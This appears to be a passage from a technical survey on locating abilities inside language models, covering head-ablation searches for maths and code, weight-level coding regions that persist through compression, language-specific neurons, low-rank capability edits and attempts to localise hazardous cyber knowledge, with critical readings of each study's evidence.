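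For mathematics, the researchers mainly used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the model solves by writing out its working. For code, they used MBPP, in which the model writes short Python functions. They also located heads for rhyming and swearing. Disabling a single head cut Llama-3.1-8B's output of swear words by 82%, although this test had only twelve prompts.

### Finding five heads among a thousand

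One way to find important heads is to disable each one in turn and measure how much performance drops. For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 1,024 evaluations of 100 questions each. But disabling the top five heads together may not reduce performance as much as disabling some other set of five. A greedy search disables the head whose loss reduces performance most, retests all the others with that head still disabled, and repeats until it has chosen five. This takes about 5,120 evaluations, or half a million answers.

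Bair and colleagues instead disable a random group of heads in each evaluation and work out afterwards which heads caused the losses. They borrowed the idea from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from very few measurements. It relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much, and on additivity, meaning that disabling several heads costs the sum of what each one costs alone. If both hold, then for any group S of disabled heads:

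score ≈ b − Σ x_h (summed over the heads h in S)

Here b is the intact score and x_h is the loss from disabling head h. Each evaluation gives one such equation. A hundred evaluations give 100 equations with 1,024 unknown losses, so infinitely many answers would fit. Lasso regression picks one by penalising the total size of the effects. It minimises

(1/2M) Σ_i (y_i − b + Σ x_h)² + λ Σ_h |x_h|

where M is the number of evaluations, y_i is the score in evaluation i, and the inner sum covers the heads disabled in that evaluation. The first term measures how badly the losses fit the scores, and λ sets how heavily large effects count against an answer. This penalty pushes most of the losses to exactly zero.

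An invented model with four heads and an intact score of 80% shows how this works.

| Heads disabled | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40% | x₁ + x₂ = 40 |
| 2 and 3 | 78% | x₂ + x₃ = 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 42% | x₁ + x₄ = 38 |

One answer that fits is a loss of 40 points for head 1, a loss of 2 for head 3 and a *gain* of 2 for head 4. The sizes of these effects add up to 44 points. A loss of 38 for head 1 and 2 for head 2, with no effect for the others, also fits and adds up to only 40. No other exact answer has a smaller total, so this is the one to choose. It identifies head 1 as the important one even though nobody disabled head 1 alone. Lasso allows an inexact fit, which is sensible because scores on 100 questions are noisy.

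For GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers ran 100 evaluations with 2% of the heads (about 20) disabled in each, so each head was disabled in only about two evaluations. Disabling many more at once would damage the model too badly to detect the effects of single heads.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) had already used linear regressions fitted to random ablations to explain a model's individual predictions. Bair and colleagues apply the same general idea to benchmark scores, with very few evaluations.

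### What the models lose

The table gives scores in per cent and losses in percentage points after the removal of five heads. The ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds. "General" is the average score on four benchmarks covering sentence completion, yes/no questions, school science and broad knowledge.

| Model | Maths, intact | Maths, lost | General, lost | Code, intact | Code, lost | General, lost |
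|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 32.2 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 1.2 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 1.3 ± 1.2 | 46.2 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 58.4 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 53.6 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 37.6 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 3.7 ± 2.3 |
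| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 36.0 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 2.2 ± 0.1 |

Removing the located heads makes all six models much worse at mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points, compared with 6.0 for removing five random heads, so general damage doesn't explain the loss. Setting the heads' outputs to zero doesn't explain it either, because the score still fell by 36.3 points when the researchers replaced the outputs with average values. The two methods don't always agree this well. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing heads with averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

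The small losses on general benchmarks are less impressive than they look. Bair and colleagues filtered out heads whose removal harmed many tasks, so some of the selectivity comes from how they chose the heads. The average loss can also hide uneven damage. Removing the code heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score by 9.1 points on the sentence-completion benchmark and by about 1 point or less on two of the others.

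The benchmarks also differ in format, because the model picks from a few given answers in the general ones but has to write a long answer in GSM8K and MBPP. A head that the model needs for any long answer would look specific to mathematics or code. The obvious check is to remove the mathematics heads and test code, then do the reverse, but the detailed results don't include these scores, so they can't show a double dissociation between the two abilities.

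### Two heads that carry numbers

The case for a real mathematics module is strongest in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the heads located with GSM8K also lowers the model's score on plain sums by 60.2 points, and removing the heads located with plain sums lowers its GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Two heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16, counting from zero) and L15H13, are in both sets. Removing just these two lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points.

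In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already identified what these two heads do in the closely related Llama-3-8B, using problems such as "226 − 68 =". L16H21 copies the first number to the last position in the text, where the model produces its answer, and L15H13 copies the second number there. Another head, L2H2, copies the minus sign. MLP neurons in the later layers then produce the answer using many rough rules. One neuron, for example, favours answers between 150 and 180 when the result lies in that range. Each rule slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they give it the highest score.

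The compressed-sensing search found the same two heads without using any of this knowledge, which is good evidence that it can identify parts with a real function. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) also found these two heads when they studied sums with three numbers, along with a head that copies the third number.

It also suggests that these heads may only move numbers around, without doing anything we would call mathematical reasoning. A written solution to a word problem usually contains several sums, and a model that can't bring the numbers together will get them wrong even if it interprets the problem correctly. One could check this by reading the damaged model's solutions to see whether they still set up the right calculations.

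The heads deliver the numbers and the MLPs do the arithmetic, which helps explain why the heads are necessary but not sufficient. Nikankin and colleagues kept all the MLPs and replaced the outputs of most heads with averages. Keeping just six heads intact preserved about 97% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

Word problems need much more of the model than plain addition does. Mamidanna and colleagues built a stripped-down version of Llama-3-8B in which the last position could read the numbers only in layers 15 and 16. It correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. When they put a simple addition into a story about John's and Jane's cookies, that figure fell to 0.5%, and when they wrote the same addition in Python, it fell to 0.1%.

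### Why code looks different in Llama and Qwen

The two families give very different results for code. Removing the selected heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MBPP score of 58.4 by only 11.7 points, compared with 1.2 for random heads. Removing the same heads lowered its score on HumanEval, another test of writing Python functions, by 15.9 points. Even the greedy search, which used 5,120 evaluations, found only a 20-point loss. Removing the top head alone lowered the score by 1.4 points, compared with 28.1 for the top mathematics head. Code writing in this model probably uses many heads, or relies more on the MLPs.

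Qwen-2.5-3B, by contrast, drops from 53.6% to 4.6%, and Qwen-2.5-14B drops to exactly zero with every seed. I would expect a model that had lost only some of its programming skill to still solve a few easy problems. A score of zero might mean that the model no longer produces anything a grader can run, perhaps because it repeats itself or gets the format wrong. Reading the outputs or testing the Qwen models on a second code benchmark would show what went wrong.

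Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B have fairly similar MBPP scores, but losing five heads affects them very differently, so a map could add information that the scores don't provide. The next step would be to test whether this difference predicts anything, such as which model does better on unfamiliar programming problems. Bair and colleagues didn't test this.

### Universal heads

The researchers call the heads they filtered out universal heads, because removing a single one harms many different tasks. Most are in the first two layers. Without one of these, L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B loses 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. It also makes a different kind of error. On GSM8K it often repeats one sentence of its working, and it answers every MBPP problem with the same function for checking whether a number is prime.

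Universal heads probably do some basic job that coherent text requires. One of them, L0H31, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Many models direct surplus attention to this marker, and Bair and colleagues suggest that L0H31 may help with this.

The label "universal" slightly overstates how broadly these heads matter, though. Llama-3.1-8B rhymes and swears about as well without L1H29 as with it. In Qwen-2.5-14B, removing the head labelled universal lowers scores by 44.5 points on code and 19.7 on mathematics but only 1.9 on the general benchmarks, so it could equally be classed as a head that code and mathematics share.

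The boundary determines which heads stay on the task-specific lists. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has the largest mathematics loss (60.5 points), four of the five "mathematics" heads are in the first two layers, and one of those four is also on the model's list for rhyming. Some of the loss may therefore come from damage to basic processing.

### How much the search saves, and what it misses

Bair and colleagues compared search methods on Llama-3.1-8B:

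| Method | Evaluations | Maths, lost | Code, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 |
| Each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 |
| Compressed sensing | 100 (maths), 200 (code) | 48.4 | 16.0 |

Compressed sensing does almost as well as the greedy search with 26 to 51 times fewer evaluations. This comparison slightly overstates its performance, since its average losses over three seeds were lower, at 40.6 and 11.7 points. The evaluation counts also leave out the work of choosing the settings. The researchers recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 evaluations at each of three ablation rates. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once, so the saving applies only when someone already knows which settings work.

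The lists are also unstable. With 100 evaluations, the top five mathematics heads included on average only a third of the top five found by testing each head once. With 300 evaluations, they included 53%. Bair and colleagues explain that mathematics in this model depends mostly on two heads, so the other three places go to heads with small effects that noise can easily reorder. The code lists support this explanation, since four search methods produced four different lists and only L24H31 appeared on all of them. A list from a single run is therefore best read as one or two important heads and several with small effects.

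Additivity is a bigger worry, because it fails when backup components take over from disabled ones, an effect that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls self-repair. Suppose that heads 1 and 2 in the four-head example are backups for each other. Removing both gives 40%, but removing either one alone does no harm, so the other two tests both give 80%. The equations then give x₃ + x₄ = −40, so an additive model predicts that removing heads 3 and 4 would raise the score by a total of 40 points, when in fact those heads do nothing.

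In a real search, the method will more likely miss the pair. If each head is off in two evaluations, along with 2% of the others, the chance that its backup is ever off at the same time is about 4%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for such backups directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They first remove the main components, then search for others whose removal now does more harm than before. Nobody seems to have tried this on the code heads in Llama, where hidden backups might partly explain the small losses.

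*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) drops the additivity assumption and models interactions between heads. It used questions on American history to find heads that Llama-3.1-8B could do without. The method kept accuracy higher than Lasso did, and interactions within a layer were much stronger in the later layers. In finding harmful mathematics heads, Bair and colleagues got about the same loss as ProxySPEX (41.1 points against 41.9) with 300 evaluations instead of 500. ProxySPEX was limited to a tenth of its usual number of evaluations, but it also had an easier search, covering only layers 14 to 16, where the two main heads are. The result still suggests that assuming additivity is good enough for finding a few heads with large separate effects, though it is riskier when testing whether *any* small group of heads matters.

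### Heads whose removal helps

Some heads do lower a model's scores. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* reports that removing up to three heads raised scores on arithmetic, code and two language benchmarks in all three models tested. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%. On the code benchmark MBPP, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 47.8% to 53.0%. The other two models each gained less than two points on MBPP, or eight or nine of its 500 problems, which could easily be chance.

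The paper also uses a tiny model with three heads to work out how training could produce such heads. The model learns two tasks. Task A requires it to ignore a certain input, and task B requires it to multiply that input by a. The model has to use the same multiplier for both tasks, so training settles on a/2, which leaves each task with a squared error of a²/4. Training also tends to put each input's multiplier into one head, chosen at random. With probability 4/9, the multiplier for that input ends up in a head that neither task needs for anything else. Removing that head cuts the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to a². Because the model had already reached the best compromise between the tasks, improving one makes the other worse. It is unknown whether real models improve for the same reason when a head is removed.

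### Do larger models localise more strongly?

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities more strongly in a few heads, perhaps because extra capacity lets each head specialise. Their figures don't support this well. As model size increases, mathematics losses in Llama rise from 22.8 points to 40.8 and then stay level, while in Qwen they rise from 31.7 to 60.5 and then fall to 23.3. Code losses in Qwen are largest in the smallest model.

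Points lost are an awkward measure here, because a model can't lose more than it has. Qwen-2.5-14B scored only 45.8% on GSM8K while intact, far below the 82.6% of the 7B model. That is odd for the larger model in a family, and suggests that the test didn't bring out its full ability. Dividing each loss by the intact score gives a different picture:

| Share of score lost | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
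|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69% | 62% | 52% | 50% | 73% | 51% |
| Code | 21% | 23% | 20% | 91% | 93% | 100% |

On this measure, mathematics becomes less localised as Llama models grow. For code, localisation depends far more on model family than on size. However, five heads make up about 1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, so losing half the score is arguably more striking in the larger model. Whether mathematics becomes less localised with size therefore depends on how localisation is defined.

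There is better evidence that heads become more general as models get larger. When the researchers removed the heads located with GSM8K and tested plain sums, the Llama models, from smallest to largest, lost 2.0, 53.6 and 60.2 points. This suggests that the heads are tied to one benchmark in the 1B model but serve arithmetic more broadly in the two larger ones. Heads located with MBPP show a similar but weaker trend on HumanEval. Bair and colleagues also see signs of such a shift in their tests of hazardous knowledge.

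Results from much smaller models are mixed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words were more robust to changes in word position and part of speech in a model with 410 million weights than in one with 14 million. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that the share of specialised heads stayed between 17% and 19% in three models with 124 to 410 million weights. So heads might become more versatile without a larger share of them specialising. Three models per family are too few to tell, especially when code results differ so much between families. A fairer test would use many sizes of one model, all trained on the same data, and run the search with the same number of evaluations per head in each.

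## The weights that code writing depends on

Bair and colleagues found that removing five attention heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on code by only about a fifth, so this model probably uses much more of the network to write programs. A search over single weights can find the relevant ones even if they are scattered, with a few in one head and a few in an MLP ten layers later. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Soongsil University ran such a search on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. When they set about 0.3% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, it solved none of the Python problems in HumanEval. They then checked whether the same weights still mattered after compression and further training.

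### Scoring a single weight

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the model's prediction error on some text changes as the weight changes. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of what would happen without the weight:

change in error when the weight becomes zero ≈ −(weight × gradient)

This is the same straight-line approximation as in attribution patching, but applied to weights instead of activations. Kum and colleagues took it from *Exploring Coding Spot* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024). For each programming language, they add up a weight's gradients over all the code samples, multiply the sum by the weight and take the absolute value. The weight's code score is the total over ten languages. They left out Python because HumanEval uses it. They compute a general-text score the same way from Wikipedia articles in six languages.

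The coding region contains the weights in the top k% for code but not for general text. The example below uses three invented weights, two programming languages and one kind of general text.

| Weight | Value | Gradient, Java | Gradient, Go | Gradient, general | Code score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −6 | 4 | −0.4 | 3 + 2 = 5.0 | 0.2 |
| B | −2.0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 4 = 6.0 | 6.0 |
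| C | 0.1 | −8 | −7 | −10 | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 1.0 |

If we keep the top two on each list, we get A and B for code and B and C for general text, so only A belongs to the region. C has the steepest gradients, but it is already so close to zero that removing it would change little.

Weight A also shows the effect of dropping the sign. Removing it should raise the error on Java by 3 and lower the error on Go by 2. If the signs were kept, these effects would mostly cancel and A would score 1, less than C. The score is therefore high for weights with a large effect on code, whether they help or hurt.

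The subtraction step comes from *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which looked for weights that matter for mathematics using a simpler score, the size of the weight times the size of its input. Without the subtraction, removing the top mathematics weights also destroyed reading comprehension and general knowledge. With it, five models lost nearly all their ability to solve word problems, while their other scores fell about as much as they did when random weights were removed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the mathematics weights made up 1.5% to 1.8% of all weights and were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

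Kim and colleagues didn't subtract anything. Removing the top 0.0025% of weights from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its HumanEval score from 97.6% to 20.1%, but its score on the word problems of GSM8K fell from 76.7% to 2.4%, a proportionally larger drop. Its score on a general knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 68.0% to 42.3%. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Kim and colleagues still describe their edits as "largely preserving non-coding functionalities", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

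### Mathematics falls too

Applying a threshold of 0.5% and the subtraction to Llama-3.1-8B leaves a region of about 24 million weights. As a control, Kum and colleagues removed the same number of other weights from each weight matrix, matched for size. This is stricter than removing random weights, since larger weights tend to matter more. The table gives scores in per cent. In HellaSwag, the model chooses a sensible ending for a short passage. Perplexity measures prediction error on Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

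| Model | Removed | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | Coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Nothing | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | Coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nothing | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
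| | Coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

The control rules out the number and size of the weights as explanations for the loss of coding ability. The researchers found the region without using Python and then tested it on Python, so it also isn't tied to one programming language.

But in the larger Llama model, the GSM8K score falls by 63.5 points, and the control accounts for only 7. Kum and colleagues therefore call the region "code-biased" rather than "code-exclusive". The subtraction used only Wikipedia, which contains few worked calculations, so it would not remove weights that code and mathematics share. One would expect such sharing if code belongs to a broader formal reasoning module, as in Han and colleagues' map. Subtracting the top mathematics weights as well would show whether anything specific to code remains.

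The region looks more specific in the other two models, where disabling it lowers the GSM8K score by only 7 or 8 points more than the control does. These smaller differences are uncertain because every figure comes from a single run. In Mistral, the GSM8K scores for controls of increasing size were 43.5%, 52.0%, 39.0% and 34.5%, so scores vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the region.

Llama-3.1-8B also lost 10 points on HellaSwag, and its perplexity nearly doubled, even though the researchers had spared the weights most important for Wikipedia text. Part of this damage comes from pushing the HumanEval score all the way to zero. At a threshold of 0.25%, the model's HumanEval score had already fallen to 3.7%, while it still scored 47.5% on GSM8K.

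As with the Qwen models that lost their code heads, a score of zero could also mean only that the model's programs no longer run. Indentation and brackets are common in code and rare in Wikipedia, so the region probably includes weights that help produce them. Asking the damaged model what a given program prints would help test this.

### After compression and further training

Companies often modify a model before they use it, by quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits), pruning it (setting the least useful weights to zero) or training it on their own data. Kum and colleagues tested three methods of quantising to 4 bits and three methods of pruning 30% of the weights. To test further training, they trained two copies of each model on the same 500 general instructions. They updated all the weights in the first copy and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on the second. LoRA freezes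 the original weights and learns a compact correction to add to them. They found the region in the first copy and removed it from the second.

This gave 21 pairs of models. Removing the old region from the changed model reduced its HumanEval score to zero or nearly zero in almost every pair. Mistral with LoRA kept the most, just under a tenth of its score. Matched controls left between 61% and 115% of the score.

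The researchers also repeated the search on each changed model. The new region contained between 22% and 73% of the old region's weights, with a median of about 60%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different samples recovered at least 92.7% of the weights, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. Even the lowest overlap, 22%, is far more than the roughly 0.3% that two random sets of this size would share.

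To find out which weights still mattered, they divided the weights in the two regions into shared, lost (only in the old region) and new (only in the new one), and removed each group separately. Here are three of the 21 pairs, with HumanEval scores and the number of weights removed, in millions. AWQ and GPTQ are quantisation methods, and magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.

| Model and change | Overlap | Nothing removed | Shared removed | Lost removed | New removed |
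|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 71% | 57.9 | 0.6 (16.9M) | 45.1 (6.8M) | 48.8 (6.4M) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 41% | 48.8 | 0.6 (4.2M) | 18.9 (6.1M) | 33.5 (5.8M) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, magnitude pruning | 22% | 53.0 | 22.6 (5.3M) | 13.4 (18.4M) | 6.1 (14.9M) |

Removing the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of the 21 pairs, including six of the seven in which they were the smallest group. The shared weights are probably the ones with the highest scores, since weights near the threshold can drop out more easily. Removing the shared weights alone reached exactly zero in only four pairs, so the other weights contribute too.

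The exception is the last row of the table. Pruning had already cut this model's GSM8K score from 81.5% to 42.5%. Even here, the shared weights did the most harm per weight, at about 6 points per million, compared with 2 for the lost weights and 3 for the new ones. The researchers didn't run matched controls for these three groups.

The old region still matters, which isn't very surprising because compression methods try to preserve what a model computes. The changes in the new region are more informative. If two lists that share only 60% of their weights can both be used to eliminate coding, neither is the unique set of weights that coding depends on. Someone who wants to disable coding in a compressed model could therefore reuse the old map, but a difference between two models' maps doesn't show that they write code differently. Kum and colleagues also conclude that overlap doesn't predict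 whether the old region can still be used to disable coding, but it nearly always could, so there was hardly any variation to predict.

### Neurons for single programming languages

A model might also have separate parts for separate programming languages. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They scored neurons in both the attention layers and the MLPs for each of five languages. A neuron's score for a language is the size of its activation times the size of its gradient, averaged over code in that language. A neuron counts as specific to Python if its score for Python is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. Neurons that are highly active for all five languages form a separate "language-agnostic" set.

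They set each group to zero and compared it with a random group of the same size. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| C++ (2,290) | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Random (2,290) | 31.1 | 42.1 | 36.6 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
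| Python (4,656) | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Random (4,656) | 36.6 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| Go (315) | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Random (315) | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| Language-agnostic (12,087) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random (12,087) | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

Go and Python come close to a double dissociation. Removing 315 Go neurons nearly eliminates the ability to write Go and barely affects Python, while removing the Python neurons harms Python far more than Go. Other languages separate less well. In Llama, removing the Python neurons reduces JavaScript performance almost as much as Python performance, although in Qwen it reduces JavaScript performance by only about 1%.

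Activations alone identify these neurons poorly. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) measured how unevenly each neuron fires across languages, and found language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages but not for Java or C#. Yin and colleagues tested the same measure by ablation. Removing the neurons identified for Python lowered the Python score by less than 4 points, and removing those identified for Java slightly raised the Java score.

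The evidence for the language-agnostic neurons is the weakest, although their result seems the most dramatic. Removing the same number of random neurons, less than 1% of the total, lowered Llama's score by 54% to 77%, depending on the language, and Qwen's by 49% to 69%. In Llama, this left a Go score of only 8 points, so removing the chosen neurons instead could lower the score by at most 8 points more. Since scores can't fall below zero, the test can't show how much more these neurons matter than random ones. Removing any set of this size with slightly more influence than average might have produced the same zeros.

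The random sets also match the chosen ones in number but not in activity, and the language-agnostic neurons are very active by definition. Yin and colleagues tested only code, so they can't rule out that the model lost the ability to write anything. The safest conclusion is that the model needs these neurons to write code, but it may need them to write any text.

The large harm from random ablation is surprising, because ablating a random 1% of units in AlKhamissi and colleagues' models had little effect on language. Writing a program may be more fragile, because one wrong token can ruin it. One random draw is also an unreliable control. In the table, ablating 2,290 random neurons did more damage than ablating 4,656 in four of the five languages.

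In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied a habit rather than an ability, the tendency of code models to write Python when nobody specifies a language. In 15 combinations of model and target language, they searched for heads and MLP blocks that carry the choice of language, then compared each set they found with 30 random sets. When the search could keep 12 candidates, the set it found beat the random sets in one combination. When it could keep 40, the set it found did so in six, including that one. The number of candidates kept, which researchers often choose for convenience, can therefore determine whether a behaviour looks localised.

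Activations provide some further evidence that programming languages share machinery inside the model. Yin and colleagues found that the same function written in different languages produced similar activations in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. For identifying programs that do the same thing, comparing activations from layer 9 also worked better than asking the model. The F1 score, which penalises both missed pairs and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for activations and 0.68 for the model's answers. The activations may contain information that the answers don't reveal, but the comparison favours the activations because the researchers tuned the similarity threshold on a validation set and questioned a base model, which has no special training in following instructions.

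### A small change to many weights

*SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) describes an ability as a low-rank change to the model's weights, distributed over its layers. It rejects the assumption that particular components control particular abilities, because an ability may use many components, and those components may also serve other abilities.

A layer's weights form matrices, or grids of numbers. The simplest low-rank change, of rank 1, multiplies a column of numbers by a row of numbers. The column (1, 2) and the row (3, 1, 4) give:

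| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |

This changes all six entries, but the second row is twice the first, so five numbers describe the whole change. A rank-2 change adds two such patterns together, so in a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, 16,384 numbers can specify a change to all 16.8 million weights. Kum and colleagues remove a few weights, whereas Fu and colleagues change many weights slightly in a coordinated way.

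They train the change with LoRA, but where ordinary training makes right answers more likely, theirs reduces

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The aim is to change the model so that it no longer prefers "bonjour" to "adios" as the French for "hello". One penalty limits how much the change affects ordinary text, and two others keep the change small and sparse.

In Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered accuracy on five tasks by 20 to 43 percentage points, while perplexity stayed within 0.1 of its original value. Fu and colleagues also added noise to components chosen by eight other methods, including attribution patching. This lowered accuracy less and usually harmed the model's general performance more.

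The comparison doesn't settle whether abilities are spread across the network. The other methods only determine where to add noise, but SCALPEL trains its change to limit the effect on ordinary text, which is a large advantage. All the methods could alter only ten components per task, so SCALPEL didn't succeed here by spreading its change across the whole network.

The evidence for low rank is also weak. On common-sense questions, a rank-2 change lowered accuracy by 21 points, but changes of rank 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by only 3. Fu and colleagues interpret the generally weaker results at higher ranks as support for their view. But a rank-4 method can make any change that a rank-2 method can, so it can do worse only if training fails to find that change. The test sets contained 20 to 40 questions, so a difference of 3 points is about one answer.

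Like many unlearning methods, this training may hide an ability instead of removing it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the change they find may not be unique or minimal.

None of their 24 tasks involves writing code, so nobody has tested this account on the ability that Kum and colleagues studied. The two accounts may also be compatible, since a region of scattered weights doesn't require any one component to control coding. Researchers could compare them by training a low-rank change that disables coding and measuring how much of it falls on the weights in the coding region.

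### Using the map to change a model

If an ability depends on the located weights, changing them should strengthen or remove it with few side effects. Christ and colleagues multiplied the weights they had located for mathematics by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, and GSM8K performance rose by between 4% and 17% with no meaningful loss on other tests. Scaling up random weights also helped sometimes, but less consistently.

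Yin and colleagues trained Llama further on one programming language at a time, updating only the weight matrices that contain that language's neurons. Performance on the other languages fell by an average of 2.6%, compared with 7.0% with LoRA. This is promising, but the scores move in steps of two points, which suggests only about 50 problems per language. The researchers also didn't compare their choice of matrices with a random selection, so the benefit might come simply from training fewer weights.

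Deleting specific knowledge has proved harder. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested four ways of locating the weights or features behind a piece of knowledge before deleting it, and none clearly beat edits made without a map. In one test, deleting the located components lowered accuracy on the target from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged knowledge of related films. Deleting random components was less specific, so the map contained some information about where the knowledge was, but not enough to remove it without damaging related knowledge.

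## What has been located for offensive cyber ability

Skill at attacking computer systems is one of the abilities that most worry developers, and those who want to remove or monitor it would like to know where it is in the model. This "cyber ability" covers at least four things, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. The first is recalling facts about security, such as what a certain type of malware does. The second is recognising a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. The third is writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw. The fourth is running a long operation, which involves exploring a network with various tools and changing the plan when something fails.

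Researchers have looked inside models for the parts behind the first two abilities. No published study seems to have located the parts that models need to write exploits or carry out long operations.

### Security knowledge and lettered answers

Bair and colleagues ran their search for attention heads on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the five heads located for each subject lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score only slightly, from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. Removing five mathematics heads had cut the same model's score on word problems by about half.

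Even the small loss in cybersecurity may have little to do with security. Most of it came from a single head, and the lists of heads for different subjects overlap. L31H14, a head in the last layer, appears on the lists for biology, cybersecurity and simple arithmetic. It may help the model choose between the answer options, whatever the subject.

In the two smaller Llama models, by contrast, removing one head reduced all three WMDP scores to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The table shows scores in per cent. MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains the word problems.

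| Model | Head removed | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 64.5 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 65.7 |
| | L0H14 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 23.7 | 46.8 | 64.4 |
| | L0H16 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 46.8 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 56.5 | 43.6 | 36.4 | 45.9 | 38.1 | 32.9 |
| | L0H22 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 34.0 |

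Removing L0H14 harms performance on MMLU, which covers subjects from law to history, as much as it harms performance on cybersecurity. Bair and colleagues therefore suggest that these heads help the model answer knowledge-based multiple-choice questions, whatever the subject. Testing only cybersecurity and mathematics would have made L0H14 look like a security head.

Removing these heads doesn't affect scores on ARC, which also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In the usual versions of MMLU and WMDP, the model is given four answers labelled A to D and picks a letter. In the usual version of ARC, testers instead compare the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. So the heads probably help the model match an answer to its letter. If so, removing them leaves the model's knowledge of security intact, and testers could confirm this by asking the same questions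 without letters.

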